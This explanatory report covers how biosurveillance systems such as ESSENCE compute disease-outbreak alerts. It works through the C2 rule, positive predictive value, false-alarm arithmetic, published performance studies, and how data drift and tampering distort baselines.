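# Data manipulation, drift and false alarms in biosurveillance models

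## What biosurveillance models do

Biosurveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of data to detect disease outbreaks or biological agents early. Traditional disease tracking is slow because a doctor must make a diagnosis, a laboratory must confirm it and someone must report it to the health department. In the late 1990s, American institutions began building automated systems that use earlier, rougher evidence, partly because they feared a bioterrorist attack. The anthrax letters of 2001 led to a large increase in funding. Kman and Bachmann (2012), in *Biosurveillance*, put US allocations to biodefence and biosurveillance since that year at almost $32 billion. They also note that clinicians working with laboratory technicians, not surveillance systems, diagnosed the first West Nile cases of 1999 and the anthrax cases of 2001.

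In biosurveillance, a model is any procedure that uses such data to estimate whether something unusual is happening, from a simple calculation to a large neural network. Any model can fail because normal conditions have changed since it was built or because someone has tampered with the data. Even without these problems, most of its warnings can be false because outbreaks and attacks are so rare.

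### From a hospital visit to a decision

When a patient arrives at an emergency department, an admission clerk or triage nurse types a short phrase giving the reason for the visit, such as "cough and fever". This phrase is called the chief complaint. According to *Utility of a near real-time emergency department syndromic surveillance system*, a study of injuries in New York City, health departments build their disease categories from chief complaints. But hospital staff write them for the hospital's purposes and have no particular reason to keep the wording stable for epidemiologists.

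The hospital then sends a record without the man's name to the state or local health department, or to a regional exchange that pools medical data. According to CDC's *NSSP and Health Care Providers*, the record holds the chief complaint, diagnosis codes, patient characteristics and location. (CDC is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention; NSSP is its National Syndromic Surveillance Program.) The record then goes to a shared cloud system, the BioSense Platform, usually within 24 hours of the visit. According to CDC's *About NSSP*, the program covers more than 7,500 facilities and 85% of US emergency departments, and receives over 10.2 million electronic messages a day. Reporting is faster in some states. In Florida, 99% of participating emergency rooms and urgent-care centres report at least every two hours, according to the Florida Department of Health's *ESSENCE-FL* (2026).

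The next step is classification, which the BioSense Platform does with ESSENCE. This program grew out of Johns Hopkins University and US Army projects, and CDC adopted it as its standard tool in 2014. According to Burkom, Loschen and colleagues (2021) in *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*, the software removes duplicates and invalid characters, expands abbreviations, corrects some misspellings and then assigns the visit to one or more syndromes, which are groups of visits whose symptoms fit a type of disease. It assigns them using weighted keywords, some of which count for a category and some against. For example, "vomiting" puts a visit in the gastrointestinal group. San Diego County's system, as *Modeling acute respiratory illness during the 2007 San Diego wildland fires* describes it, would file "cough with fever" under fever,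 influenza-like illness and respiratory illness. In that study, the researchers excluded many mentions of chest pain from their chest-pain category because the surrounding words pointed to an injury or recent surgery.

Our patient now adds one to the day's count in each of three categories. The software compares each count with a baseline, the level or pattern of data expected when nothing unusual is happening. ESSENCE bases its baselines on recent weeks rather than past years, partly because many data streams have no stable history longer than a year and partly because busy staff will not wait several minutes for an answer. If the count is far enough above the baseline, allowing for the usual day-to-day variation, the software raises an alert, which is a signal that data depart from the baseline or match a threat. It tests only for unusually high counts, since low ones mostly come from closed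 clinics and broken connections.

A false alarm is an alert raised when the event the system looks for is absent. Some false alarms are unavoidable, because a department that follows a dozen syndromes in several age groups and districts runs so many tests each day that chance alone will push a few counts over the alert threshold. ESSENCE therefore offers a summary method that limits the expected share of false alerts in the list.

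Adjudication is the human decision on whether an alert is real and what should follow. An epidemiologist opens the records behind the count, looks for what the patients have in common and may call the hospital. Burkom and colleagues stress in their 2021 overview that the algorithms exist to direct the attention of a small staff and cannot identify an outbreak without supporting evidence. They say that successful users do not act on an algorithm's alert alone.

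A single record is sometimes enough to start the process. In June 2018 the health department of Maricopa County, Arizona, was searching for signs of Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne disease not endemic there. It found one child's record and called the hospital, which reversed a medication decision that might have killed the child. Florida's system also flags individual visits, in daily "Visits of Interest" emails to its users. The Florida Department of Health credits the system with identifying over 2,200 cases of reportable disease in 2025.

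### Four families of system

The hospital example belongs to syndromic surveillance, the monitoring of symptoms and other signs that appear before diagnoses are confirmed. Emergency-department complaints are its main input, but ESSENCE users have also followed sales of over-the-counter remedies, school absences, ambulance calls and calls to poison centres. The system alerts its user, typically an epidemiologist in a state or local health department, when a count is too high.

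In BioWatch, the US air-sampling programme, staff collect filters from air samplers every day and laboratories test them for the genetic material of selected threat agents. The results go to federal and local officials. The Department of Homeland Security's *BioWatch* (2026) gives 8 to 12 hours from collection to a confirmed positive, and stresses that a detection does not mean that an attack has occurred. Soil and air contain many microbes, including near neighbours, which are harmless organisms genetically close enough to a threat agent to trigger its test.

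Sequence classifiers label genetic sequences read from a patient's swab, a wastewater sample or an air filter. The label identifies a species, a variant or a possible threat, and often comes with a confidence score. The users are usually laboratory scientists. The task is hardest with metagenomic data, the mixed sequences of everything in a sample, because the classifier has to find a few fragments of a dangerous organism among a very large number from harmless ones.

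Event-based surveillance finds outbreaks by scanning news, social media and informal reports. It gives analysts leads, which are articles or clusters of articles about an unexplained illness. The largest such system is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which the World Health Organization hosts in Berlin. More than 110 member states use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. The newsletter EIOS (2025) describes how users from Ghana's health, veterinary, environmental and disaster agencies scan the media together, verify what they find and pass it on for a national response.

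### Fixed rules and trained models

A fixed rule is an instruction that people write in advance, such as "put vomiting in the gastrointestinal group" or "raise an alert when today's count exceeds the recent average by a set margin". The second instruction stays the same even though the average changes daily. To build a trained model, people supply past examples, often with the right answers attached, and an algorithm uses them to determine how to weigh the evidence. A trained model can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down, including accidental ones, and is harder to inspect than a fixed rule.

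Trained models have mostly not replaced the rules in American syndromic surveillance. ESSENCE was still the shared platform at the national symposium in February 2026. CDC's *Advancing Syndromic Surveillance Through Connection* (2026) reports that participants there pressed for more automated and more local alerting. The designers of ESSENCE concede that their algorithms cannot match models that researchers develop afterwards on historical data with the target events already labelled. But a health department rarely has such data for its current concern, and a method that needs only a few weeks of history can run on almost any data.

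*数智疾控 翻开“十五五”新篇章* (刘, 2026), a report for the newspaper China Youth Daily, describes national software in China that uses AI models to read electronic medical records in over 50,000 medical institutions. The software prompts the doctor, who confirms or rejects the case. Government officials say the time from diagnosis to report has fallen from 5.2 hours to 3.7. In Shanghai, a related system screens pneumonia patients for more than 20 warning signs, such as several members of one household seeking care at about the same time, even at different hospitals. Some of what the newspaper calls AI may therefore be closer to a list of written rules.

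Event-based systems also use AI routinely, because no staff could read the world's news unaided. EIOS 2.0, launched in October 2025, includes AI. BEACON, a Boston University programme, uses it to search media worldwide for early clues. However, Boston 25 News' *‘Translates into lives saved’* (2026) reports that trained people verify each signal before it goes to health officials and the public.

For metagenomic threat detection, by contrast, DHS is evidently still looking for the tool it wants. In September 2026 it opened a prize contest for algorithms that can separate threats from background in environmental samples, with entries due on October 14 (ExecutiveGov, *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection*, 2026). The research literature does not settle which models would be suitable. Chan reviewed 77 studies of machine learning for infectious disease in 2025 and found that researchers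 had not validated most of the models in different groups of patients.

### Measuring and naming the failures

Suppose a health department runs a system for 1,000 days, and an outbreak begins on 10 of them.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real events that raise an alert. If the system raises an alert on 8 of the 10 outbreak days, its sensitivity is 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of event-free tests that raise no alert. If 960 of the other 990 days pass without one, specificity is about 97%.
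- **Positive predictive value (PPV)** is the share of alerts that correspond to real events. Here there are 38 alerts and 8 are real, so PPV is about 21%.

The last two figures can differ widely because outbreaks are rare. Between October 2025 and September 2026, for example, Shanghai's system examined more than 220,000 cases of infectious pneumonia and flagged over 1,700, or about 0.8%. Investigators ruled out unexplained pneumonia, the system's target, in all of the flagged cases. If the disease really was absent, the system's specificity was above 99%, its PPV was zero, and its sensitivity can't be calculated because there were no true cases to detect.

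Drift is a change over time in the data, or in what the data mean, that makes a trained model less accurate. The same changes distort a baseline that a fixed rule computes. Tarrant County's *Syndromic Surveillance*, a Texas health department's guide to its data, gives the example of a syndrome's count rising only because total visits have risen. Drift can also come from the software that processes the data. CDC scheduled a move to new software for parsing raw hospital messages for spring 2026, and such a change can alter counts.

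Poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns or computes its baseline. For example, if false visits enter the past month's records, the system's baseline for a normal day will be too high. Input manipulation means altering a record or sequence so that an already trained model misclassifies it, as when a changed sequence record leads a classifier to label a dangerous organism harmless. Defenders have to repair the model or its baseline after poisoning, whereas after input manipulation they need to correct the record, because the model itself has not changed.

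On the path of the emergency-department visit, the failures enter at these points:

| Stage | Drift | Tampering | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | A hospital joins the network or changes its coding | False or altered records enter | Duplicate records inflate a count |
| Classification | Staff use new words, or old words for a new disease | Input manipulation produces a wrong label | A harmless visit fits the category |
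| Baseline | Past weeks no longer resemble the present | Poisoning shifts the expected level | An outdated baseline makes an ordinary day look high |
| Alert | An old threshold no longer suits the data | Earlier tampering hides or creates an alert | Chance produces some high counts |
| Adjudication | Staff judge by an outdated sense of normal | False supporting evidence misleads staff | Staff investigate and dismiss the alert |

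### Why one repair can cause another failure

A county might normally see 40 respiratory visits a day until a new hospital joins the network and adds 20. For the first few days, the system raises false alarms because 60 visits is well above the expected level. As the higher counts enter the rolling baseline, the expected level rises to 60 and the alerts stop without anyone intervening, which is a good reason to let a baseline adapt.

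If the extra 20 visits came from a real epidemic, or were false records, the expected level would still be 60 after a few weeks, because the calculation doesn't account for why visits rose. A model that adapts to new data will therefore adapt to bad data too. The risk is greatest when a change is gradual. Kman and Bachmann report from a review of 35 evaluations that systems detected outbreaks better when cases rose rapidly than when they rose slowly.

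Freezing the baseline would prevent this, but the new hospital would then set off false alarms indefinitely. Staff could get rid of them by raising the alert threshold, but this would lower sensitivity. Retraining a model involves the same choice, since someone must decide which new data it should learn from. A false alarm that staff wrongly record as an outbreak becomes a bad training example for the next version.

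Burkom, Elbert and colleagues (2008) observe in *Developments in the Roles, Features, and Evaluation of Alerting Algorithms* that baseline changes can both trigger irrelevant alarms and mask important signals. They also note that health crises and large public events change how people use medical care, which may undermine surveillance just when officials need it most.

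## How an alert is computed and how often it is right

Many local health departments compute alerts with C2, a rule that needs only nine days of past data. C2 comes from the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), a set of methods that CDC developed and ESSENCE includes. It skips the two days before today, uses the seven days before those as a baseline, and raises an alert if today's count is more than three standard deviations above the baseline mean. (The standard deviation measures how far the counts typically lie from their mean.) How often such an alert is right depends partly on the rule, but at least as much on how many counts the department tests and how rare outbreaks are.

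### The C2 rule

Suppose a county's respiratory visits on the seven baseline days were 18, 22, 20, 25, 19, 21 and 22. They total 147, so the mean is 21. The squared differences from the mean are 9, 1, 1, 16, 4, 0 and 1, which add up to 32. Dividing 32 by six, one less than the number of days, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 2.3. The threshold is the mean plus three standard deviations, or about 28, so the system raises an alert if there are 29 visits today.

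*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, which sets out the EARS formulas, expresses the same test as a single number:

C2 = (today's count − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation = (29 − 21) / 2.31 = 3.46

Any value above 3 is an alert.

The rule leaves a two-day gap because outbreaks often build up over several days. Burkom (2003), in *Development, Adaptation, and Assessment of Alerting Algorithms for Biosurveillance*, calls this gap a "guardband" and explains that it keeps the early part of an outbreak out of the expected level. If an outbreak was already growing, the county might have had 25 and 27 visits on the two skipped days. C1, a related but older rule, uses the seven days immediately before today and would include those two days. Its mean would be 22.7, its standard deviation 3.0 and its threshold almost 32, so C1 would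 miss the alert that C2 raises for today's 29 visits. The C2 baseline would still include part of an outbreak that had been growing for a week.

A third version, C3, is meant to detect smaller rises that last. It subtracts 1 from the C2 value for today and each of the two previous days, counts negative results as zero, and raises an alert if the three results add up to more than 2. C2 values of 1.8, 1.7 and 1.9 would give 2.4 and an alert, although each value is well below the C2 threshold. China's national warning system runs C3 every day in each county for hand, foot and mouth disease. According to *Hand, foot and mouth disease in China*, experts set the C3 threshold at 1.3 in May 2010, and the system texts each alert to designated local staff.

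If counts followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the department knew the true mean and standard deviation, counts would exceed the three-standard-deviation threshold on about one ordinary day in 740. But C2 has to estimate both from seven days, and when those days happen to be unusually alike, the threshold comes out too low. Allowing for this raises the chance of a false alarm to about 1.5% per day, or one ordinary day in 65.

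Real counts often don't meet the assumptions behind that calculation. Shmueli and Burkom (2010), in *Statistical Challenges Facing Early Outbreak Detection in Biosurveillance*, note that syndromic data typically violate the assumptions of normality, independence between days, and a stable average and spread. *Is the answer to everything Gaussian?* (2018), which criticizes a similar rule with a 15-value baseline, adds that a threshold based on the mean and deviation does not account for trends, day-of-week effects or earlier outbreaks in the baseline. C2's baseline, for example, always contains one of each day of the week. C2 therefore compares a busy Monday with an average that includes a quiet weekend, and it produces too many alerts on Mondays and too few on Sundays.

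Rare syndromes cause a different problem. If a syndrome had no visits in the baseline week, its mean and standard deviation are both zero, and any patient would be infinitely unusual. Software therefore imposes a minimum standard deviation. With a minimum of 0.2, the threshold after an empty week is 0.6, and one patient is enough for an alert. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, which used New York City data from 2007 to 2009, raised the minimum to 1, so that an alert takes three patients. It also adjusted for total emergency visits, which stops a generally busy day from looking like an outbreak. It tested separating weekdays from weekends and lengthening the baseline to 14 or 28 days, but neither reduced the prediction error much, which is a little surprising given the Monday problem.

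### What regression and spatial scans add

Regression replaces the plain average with a prediction for each day. The version in ESSENCE that Burkom described in 2003 uses the past 28 days to estimate the current trend, the effects of weekends, holidays and the days after holidays, and how much each day's count tends to resemble the previous day's. It then tests the residual, the actual count minus the predicted one. Unlike C2, it can therefore treat 29 visits as normal on a Monday when it predicts 30, but as alarming on a Sunday when it predicts 16.

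Regression needs more history and larger counts than simpler methods do. Where the history was short or visits were sparse, as with emergency admissions from a small area, Burkom and his colleagues used the simpler methods, including those of EARS.

A spatial scan looks for an excess in one place. The software draws circles of many sizes around many points on the map and compares the cases inside each circle with the number it would expect there. If a region has N cases in total, and a circle contains O cases where E were expected, the score is:

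(O / E)^O × ((N − O) / (N − E))^(N − O)

For example, a circle might contain 22 of a region's 100 cases when its usual share is 10. Its score is about 485, meaning that the data are 485 times as likely if this circle has its own higher rate as they are if the whole region shares one rate. Because the software tries a great many circles and keeps the highest-scoring one, chance alone can produce a high score. To check how often chance produces a score as high as the real one, the software scatters the 100 cases at random many times, in line with the expected pattern, and finds the highest-scoring circle each time.

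Burkom reports a test on a scarlet fever outbreak east of Baltimore in early 2001. Using visit dates, diagnosis codes and home postcodes, the scan found one cluster of 11 cases over 7 days and another of 20 cases over 11 days, each with less than one chance in 1,000 of arising at random. His team already knew about the outbreak, so the test shows that the method can locate an outbreak but doesn't show that it would have given useful warning. The scan does not detect a rise that affects all areas in proportion, which is helpful during the flu season but would cause it to miss an outbreak spread evenly over the region.

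More elaborate methods are not reliably better. Kulessa, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2021), in *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance*, compared machine-learning systems that look for any unusual pattern with simple statistical tests run on every combination of one or two patient characteristics. They used simulated data and two years of records from a German emergency department, into which they inserted artificial outbreaks. The simple tests often did better. The comparison covers only false-alarm rates below 5%, because nobody would want to use a system with a higher rate. Even a 5% daily rate would mean a false alarm every 20 days on average.

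Siegrist and Pavlin's *Bio-ALIRT Biosurveillance Detection Algorithm Evaluation* reports a more favorable result for the advanced methods. Research teams ran their algorithms on nine months of real military and civilian health data from five American cities. The best algorithms, which included control rules applied to regression residuals, detected all 15 outbreaks of respiratory or gastrointestinal illness with one false alarm every two weeks. But that rate applied separately to each of the two types of illness in each city. Those ten data streams could produce up to 195 false alarms over 39 weeks. If we count one true alert per outbreak, more than nine in ten alerts could have been false, even from a system that detected every outbreak.

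### The arithmetic of rare events

The base rate is the share of tests in which a real event is present. Suppose a system carries out N tests with a base rate p. There are pN tests with an event, and the number that raise an alert is sensitivity × pN. There are (1 − p)N tests without an event, and the number that raise a false alarm is (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)N. PPV is the true alerts divided by all alerts. N cancels out:

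PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

When p is tiny, the right-hand part of the denominator dominates unless specificity is extremely close to 100%.

A hypothetical health department follows 1,000 daily data streams, one for each of 20 syndromes in each of 50 districts. On a day without an outbreak, each stream has a 0.001 probability of a false alarm, so specificity is 99.9%. Two outbreaks occur each year. Each appears in one stream on one day, and the system detects it with probability 0.9.

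The department carries out 365,000 tests a year and gets about 365 false alarms. It can expect 1.8 true alerts in that time, so staff see roughly one alert a day. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are real, is therefore 1.8 / 366.8, or about 0.5% (one in 200).

These assumptions are generous. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* describes a Brazilian study that applied C1 and C2 to weekly clinic data and compared thresholds with nominal false-alarm probabilities of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.10. The example uses the strictest of these. Standard C2 has a 1.5% chance of a false alarm under ideal conditions, which would give the same department about 15 false alarms every day.

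If the system caught every outbreak, PPV would rise only from 0.49% to 0.55%. The number of streams affects PPV far more. If the department used the same detector on a single stream and both outbreaks appeared in it, there would be about 0.4 false alarms a year and PPV would be 83%.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the department would miss about half of outbreaks. To get false alarms down to 1.8 a year, it would need a false-alarm probability of about one in 200,000 per test. If the counts follow a bell curve, the threshold has to rise from 3.1 standard deviations to 4.4. An outbreak just large enough for a 90% chance of detection at the old threshold would then have a chance of about 48%. PPV would reach about 35%.

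Alerting only when two sources agree seems better, provided their errors are independent. If the 1,000 streams form 500 pairs, and the system alerts only when both members of a pair exceed their thresholds on the same day, there will be about 0.2 false alarms a year. An outbreak visible in both streams would have an 81% chance of detection, and PPV would be about 90%. But errors in two streams are often related, because a holiday or a cold snap changes pharmacy sales and clinic visits together. An outbreak may also be visible in only one of the two streams.

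### Measured performance

Published PPVs are mostly much higher than 0.5%, but they vary so much that an average is of limited use. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and pooled the results of those that reported usable figures. The pooled PPV was 36% (95% confidence interval 14% to 66%). This would mean that about one alert in three is correct, but the interval runs from one in seven to two in three. Individual estimates ranged from 6% to 95%.

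The pooled figure also depends heavily on the method of averaging. Zhang preferred a random-effects model, which assumes that each system has its own true PPV and keeps the largest studies from dominating the average. A fixed-effect model, which assumes one common value, gives 0.87. Leaving out one estimate at a time produces random-effects figures between 0.26 and 0.43. The pool had fewer than ten PPV estimates, and more than one came from Yemen's warning system. Zhang worked alone and had not registered the protocol in advance.

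Two of the lowest figures may not be PPVs. Zhang's table of included studies gives an Austrian system for asylum seekers a 6.4% "alert rate" and a Ghanaian influenza system a 7.4% "positive rate". An alert rate is normally the share of tests that raise an alert, and a positive rate for influenza is the share of patients' samples that contain the virus. Neither measures how many alerts were right. The table also has the words "Conversation History" where part of a reference should be, so it seems not to have been proofread closely. I'd treat 0.36 as a rough sign that false alarms are common, not as a figure for planning.

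The highest figures in the range come from Yemen. Dureab, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance*, examined records from eDEWS, a national system that collects weekly reports from clinics by mobile phone. When cases of a listed disease reach a set threshold, eDEWS texts the responsible officials, and a local team checks the alert. The yearly PPV from 2013 to 2017 was 75%, 84%, 95%, 72% and 95%. The paper's discussion gives an average above 95%, which these yearly figures do not support.

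The Yemeni figures come from a working system in a country at war, which makes them valuable but less reliable. Teams could not carry out laboratory or field investigations for every alert, so Dureab and colleagues judged alerts largely by whether the cases met the official definition of the disease. They could not calculate sensitivity, because nobody knew how many outbreaks the system had missed. Some correct alerts also went unused. In 2016, clinics in Al Bayda governorate triggered many alerts for acute watery diarrhoea several weeks before the authorities declared a cholera outbreak in Sana'a, but nobody verified them in time.

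A simulation can measure sensitivity because the researchers know where they put the outbreaks. *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting* (Craig, Joshua and colleagues, 2018) used this method for the Solomon Islands, where a small group of hospitals and clinics sends weekly counts to the health ministry. The researchers took the real counts, trimmed extreme peaks that might have been unrecognised outbreaks, and added artificial outbreaks at random points. The artificial outbreaks came in four sizes and four shapes, from a single bad week to a rise lasting four weeks. The researchers made 500 versions for each site and syndrome, which gave 16,000 test datasets.

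The ministry's algorithm detected a median of 11.8% of outbreaks that raised visits by 50%, 21.3% of those that raised them by 100%, 27.5% at 150%, and 40.5% at 200%. It did best on very large outbreaks of diarrhoea, detecting 62.2%, because diarrhoea counts were relatively high and steady. Where a clinic normally saw only a few cases, ordinary variation could be larger than the outbreak.

The false alert rate was 10.8%. Craig and colleagues avoid the term "false positive rate" because real outbreaks may have remained in the background data, which would make some of the "false" alerts correct. They don't report PPV, but the formula can be used to estimate it roughly. If an ordinary week has a 10.8% chance of an alert, and each stream has one outbreak a year that adds 150% to visits, PPV is about 5%.

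### What fewer false alarms cost

The clearest measurement of the trade-off comes from *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* (2023). Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues tried to predict COVID-19 outbreaks in 97 US counties between January 2020 and January 2022. They dated the start of an outbreak to the week when each infected person began, on average, to infect more than one other. They used the first outbreak in each county for training, which left 367 for testing.

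The naive rule raised an alert whenever confirmed cases rose from one week to the next. A single-source method relied on increases in Google searches for one phrase. The multiple-source method combined the search terms and other data that had worked best in each county into one indicator, and was retrained after every outbreak. An alert counted as early if it came no more than six weeks before the outbreak began.

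| Method | Early warnings | Alerts at the start or up to two weeks late | Outbreaks without an alert | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rise in cases | 337 | 24 | 6 | 617 | 37% |
| Searches for "How long does covid last?" | 237 | 55 | 75 | 374 | 44% |
| Multiple sources | 254 | 56 | 57 | 110 | 72% |

Combining sources cut false alarms by 82%, from 617 to 110. (The paper's discussion gives 612 instead of 617.) It also reduced the share of outbreaks with an early warning from 92% to 69% and raised the number without any alert from 6 to 57. The department therefore avoids about ten false alarms for each additional outbreak that passes without an alert. Stolerman and colleagues count only 10 of the 57 outbreaks as missed. They call the other 47 "soft warnings" because the indicator rose towards the threshold without crossing it. An official might have noticed the rise, but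 only by watching the chart.

Whether fewer false alarms justify fewer early warnings depends on how much work it takes to investigate an alert and how much harm a missed outbreak does. The combined method did at least beat the single search phrase on every count in the table except late or simultaneous alerts. It had one more of those, which is not a disadvantage. The same trade-off appeared at state level, where false alarms fell from 271 to 24, but early warnings also fell, from 178 to 119 out of 202 outbreaks.

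A PPV of 72% would be hard to repeat in normal times, because the counties averaged almost four test outbreaks each in two years, a very high base rate. The six-week window also raised the PPV. The six-week periods before the 367 outbreaks cover about a fifth of all the weeks in the study, so an alert at a random moment had a fair chance of counting as early. The researchers counted separately the alerts that preceded a mild rise in cases but no outbreak, of which there were 252 for the naive rule and 36 for the combined method. If these counted as false, the two PPVs would be about 29% and 67%.

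### What counts as a true alert

These studies all compare alerts with reality, but they define reality differently.

| Study | Evidence | What makes an alert true |
|---|---|---|
| Dureab and colleagues | Records of a working system | A local team verifies that the cases meet the definition and threshold |
| Craig and colleagues | Real counts with artificial outbreaks | It coincides with an outbreak that the researchers added |
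| Stolerman and colleagues | Pandemic data, tested in time order | Estimated transmission rises above the outbreak level within six weeks |
| Siegrist and Pavlin | Past health records from five cities | It falls within an outbreak that an expert panel identified in the same records |

Each definition can make a system look more accurate than it is. The expert panel in the five-city test used much the same data as the algorithms and ran a simple detection program to help find the outbreaks. Nobody asked the local health authorities whether an outbreak had occurred. A high score therefore means that the algorithms agreed with the experts about which rises looked unusual. In Yemen, a team could verify an alert by confirming that a clinic had seen enough cases of a disease to trigger it, whether or not those cases were part of a new outbreak.

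The choice of unit matters just as much. In the example with 1,000 streams, suppose each outbreak appeared ten times, in different districts or on successive days. There would be 18 true alerts a year instead of 1.8, and PPV would rise to almost 5%, but the department would learn of no more outbreaks.

In Yemen, teams verified 1,561 alerts in 2013, when the authorities confirmed six outbreaks. In 2017 they verified 120,637 out of 126,555 alerts, and the system detected five outbreaks. The PPV for 2017 is 95% if every verified alert counts as true, but it would be 0.004% if only the first alert for each outbreak did. Thousands of alerts may well have come from different clinics reporting the same epidemic, and each could be useful to the local team that had to respond.

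## How shifting baselines degrade models built on case counts

The false-alarm rates calculated above hold only while typical daily counts stay stable, and those counts often shift. In spring 2020, visits to American emergency departments fell by 42%, and neither the previous month nor the previous year was a usable baseline. Smaller shifts, such as a hospital joining the network, are routine.

### Three kinds of drift

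Let x be what a model receives about a patient, such as age and chief complaint, and y be what it has to infer, such as whether the patient has influenza. P(x) is the distribution of patient records, P(y) is how common influenza is among the patients, and P(y|x) is the probability that a patient with a given record has influenza.

The distribution of inputs, P(x), changes when the mix of patients changes. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Emergency Department Visits* (Hartnett, Kite-Powell and colleagues, 2020) reports that children aged ten or under made up 12% of US emergency visits in April 2019 and 6% a year later. Even if the probability of each label given a record had stayed the same, a classifier's average accuracy could still have changed, because most classifiers are more accurate for some age groups than for others.

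P(y) changes when a disease becomes more or less common. *A “Pandemic-Proof” Methodology for Outbreak Detection* (van Deursen, Raven and colleagues, 2025) reports that notifications of invasive group A streptococcal disease in the Netherlands ran at about five times their earlier rate between September 2022 and December 2023. Such a change alters a classifier's positive predictive value (PPV) even if the classifier and the disease's symptoms stay the same. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, PPV is 80% when 20% of patients have the disease and about 25% when 2% do.

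P(y|x) changes when the same record becomes stronger or weaker evidence of a disease. "Cough and fever" is fair evidence of influenza in an ordinary winter, but it was much weaker evidence in April 2020, because COVID-19 causes the same symptoms and influenza had almost vanished. Hartnett and colleagues found that the share of visits with an influenza diagnosis was about a sixth of what it had been a year earlier.

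Bayes' theorem connects the three quantities:

P(y|x) = P(x|y) × P(y) / P(x)

If a disease becomes rarer, a coughing patient is less likely to have it, so a change in prevalence, P(y), can look like a change in how symptoms relate to the disease. To distinguish the two, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing for changes in P(x|y), the mix of records among patients who have the disease. A change in prevalence alone does not affect that mix. The test needs many patients with confirmed diagnoses, which syndromic systems lack at first.

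*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) notes that authors use "data drift" and "concept drift" in different senses. The right term can also depend on the stage of the system. When a hospital joins a network, the classifier that sorts visits into syndromes receives a different mix of records, which is a change in P(x). The alerting rule then uses the day's count to infer whether there is an outbreak. For this rule, P(y|x) has changed, because a count of sixty respiratory visits used to be good evidence of an outbreak and is now ordinary.

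### Where the shifts come from

Some changes recur, such as the winter rise in respiratory illness, and a model with a few years of data can predict them. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey of methods, distinguishes recurring changes from abrupt, gradual and incremental ones. A new diagnostic code takes effect on a set date, but it may change the data gradually because hospitals start to use it at different times.

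People's willingness to seek care can change within days. In Hong Kong, 66.7% of people reported staying away from hospitals during the SARS epidemic for fear of infection (cited in Reis, Kohane and Mandl, 2007, *An Epidemiological Network Model for Disease Outbreak Detection*). News coverage can have the opposite effect. When the first British COVID-19 cases made headlines in early 2020, England's syndromic indicators rose for the symptoms the media had described. Elliot, Harcourt and colleagues (2020) explain in *The COVID-19 pandemic* that telephone helplines react to news more than other sources do, so the national team prioritised the sources that had reacted less in the past.

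The set of hospitals also changes. Hartnett and colleagues had data from an average of 3,173 US hospitals in April 2019, covering about 66% of emergency visits, and from 3,467 hospitals a year later, covering about 73%. The extra hospitals hid part of the fall in visits. If both coverage estimates are right, the true fall was nearer 47% than the reported 42%. *Issues in Building a Nursing Home Syndromic Surveillance System with Textmining* describes a system that mined the text of nursing-home records. Its weekly syndrome counts more than doubled between the first and second year, while the data flow was still building up, and the researchers left the first year out of their analysis.

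Introducing a new code can lower the count in an existing indicator because staff record some cases under the new code instead. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, English health services introduced codes for swine flu, and the surveillance team could still count them under influenza-like illness. In 2020 the services introduced separate COVID-19 codes, which the surveillance systems were not set up to receive. Calls about coughs to NHS 111, the national health helpline, then appeared to fall because staff were recording many of them as possible COVID-19. Elliot and colleagues say that such changes left some indicators hard to interpret and others unusable. The team had to work out with each data supplier which codes it used, add them to the daily extracts and build new indicators.

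Baselines also shift when changes in insurance eligibility alter who uses a clinic and when pharmacy promotions alter how much cold medicine people buy, according to Burkom and colleagues. Large public events may have only a modest effect. Reis and colleagues report that emergency visits in Sydney rose by 5% during the 2000 Olympics, and they suspect that temporary clinics at such events absorb much of the demand.

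### When total visits change

A common protection is to monitor a syndrome's share of all visits instead of its count. This works when a change affects every kind of visit by the same proportion. Suppose a region normally has 1,000 visits a day, 100 of them respiratory. Then fear of an epidemic elsewhere keeps people with sprains, rashes and minor cuts at home. Total visits fall to 600 while respiratory visits stay at 100, so the respiratory share rises from 10% to 16.7% even though illness has not increased.

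A detector that adjusts for total visits would probably raise an alert. *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* (Tokars, Burkom and colleagues, 2009) describes an adjustment that multiplies today's total by the syndrome's usual share. Here it gives an expected count of 600 × 0.10 = 60. If the standard deviation is about 8, which is typical for random arrivals at that level, 100 visits is about five standard deviations above the expected count. The unadjusted C2 rule would expect 100 visits and raise no alert.

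But the share can also be the better guide. If people with coughs had stayed at home as often as everyone else, a normal amount of respiratory illness would have brought in only 60 of the usual 100. The 100 who did come would mean two-thirds more respiratory illness than normal, but the count would look unchanged. The visit records are identical in both cases, so the department needs other evidence, such as laboratory results or reports from people who never visited a hospital. *The impact of social and physical distancing measures on COVID-19 activity* describes one source of such reports in England, Flusurvey, a web survey in which about 4,500 participants answered questions about their symptoms each week.

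The example is close to what happened in England in March 2020. Elliot and colleagues report that the share of emergency visits for acute respiratory infection rose sharply, while the number was largely unchanged or slightly below that of the preceding winter. The share of heart patients, by contrast, looked stable although their number had fallen by almost 50%, which was alarming because heart attacks had presumably not halved. The team switched its emergency-department reports from percentages to counts.

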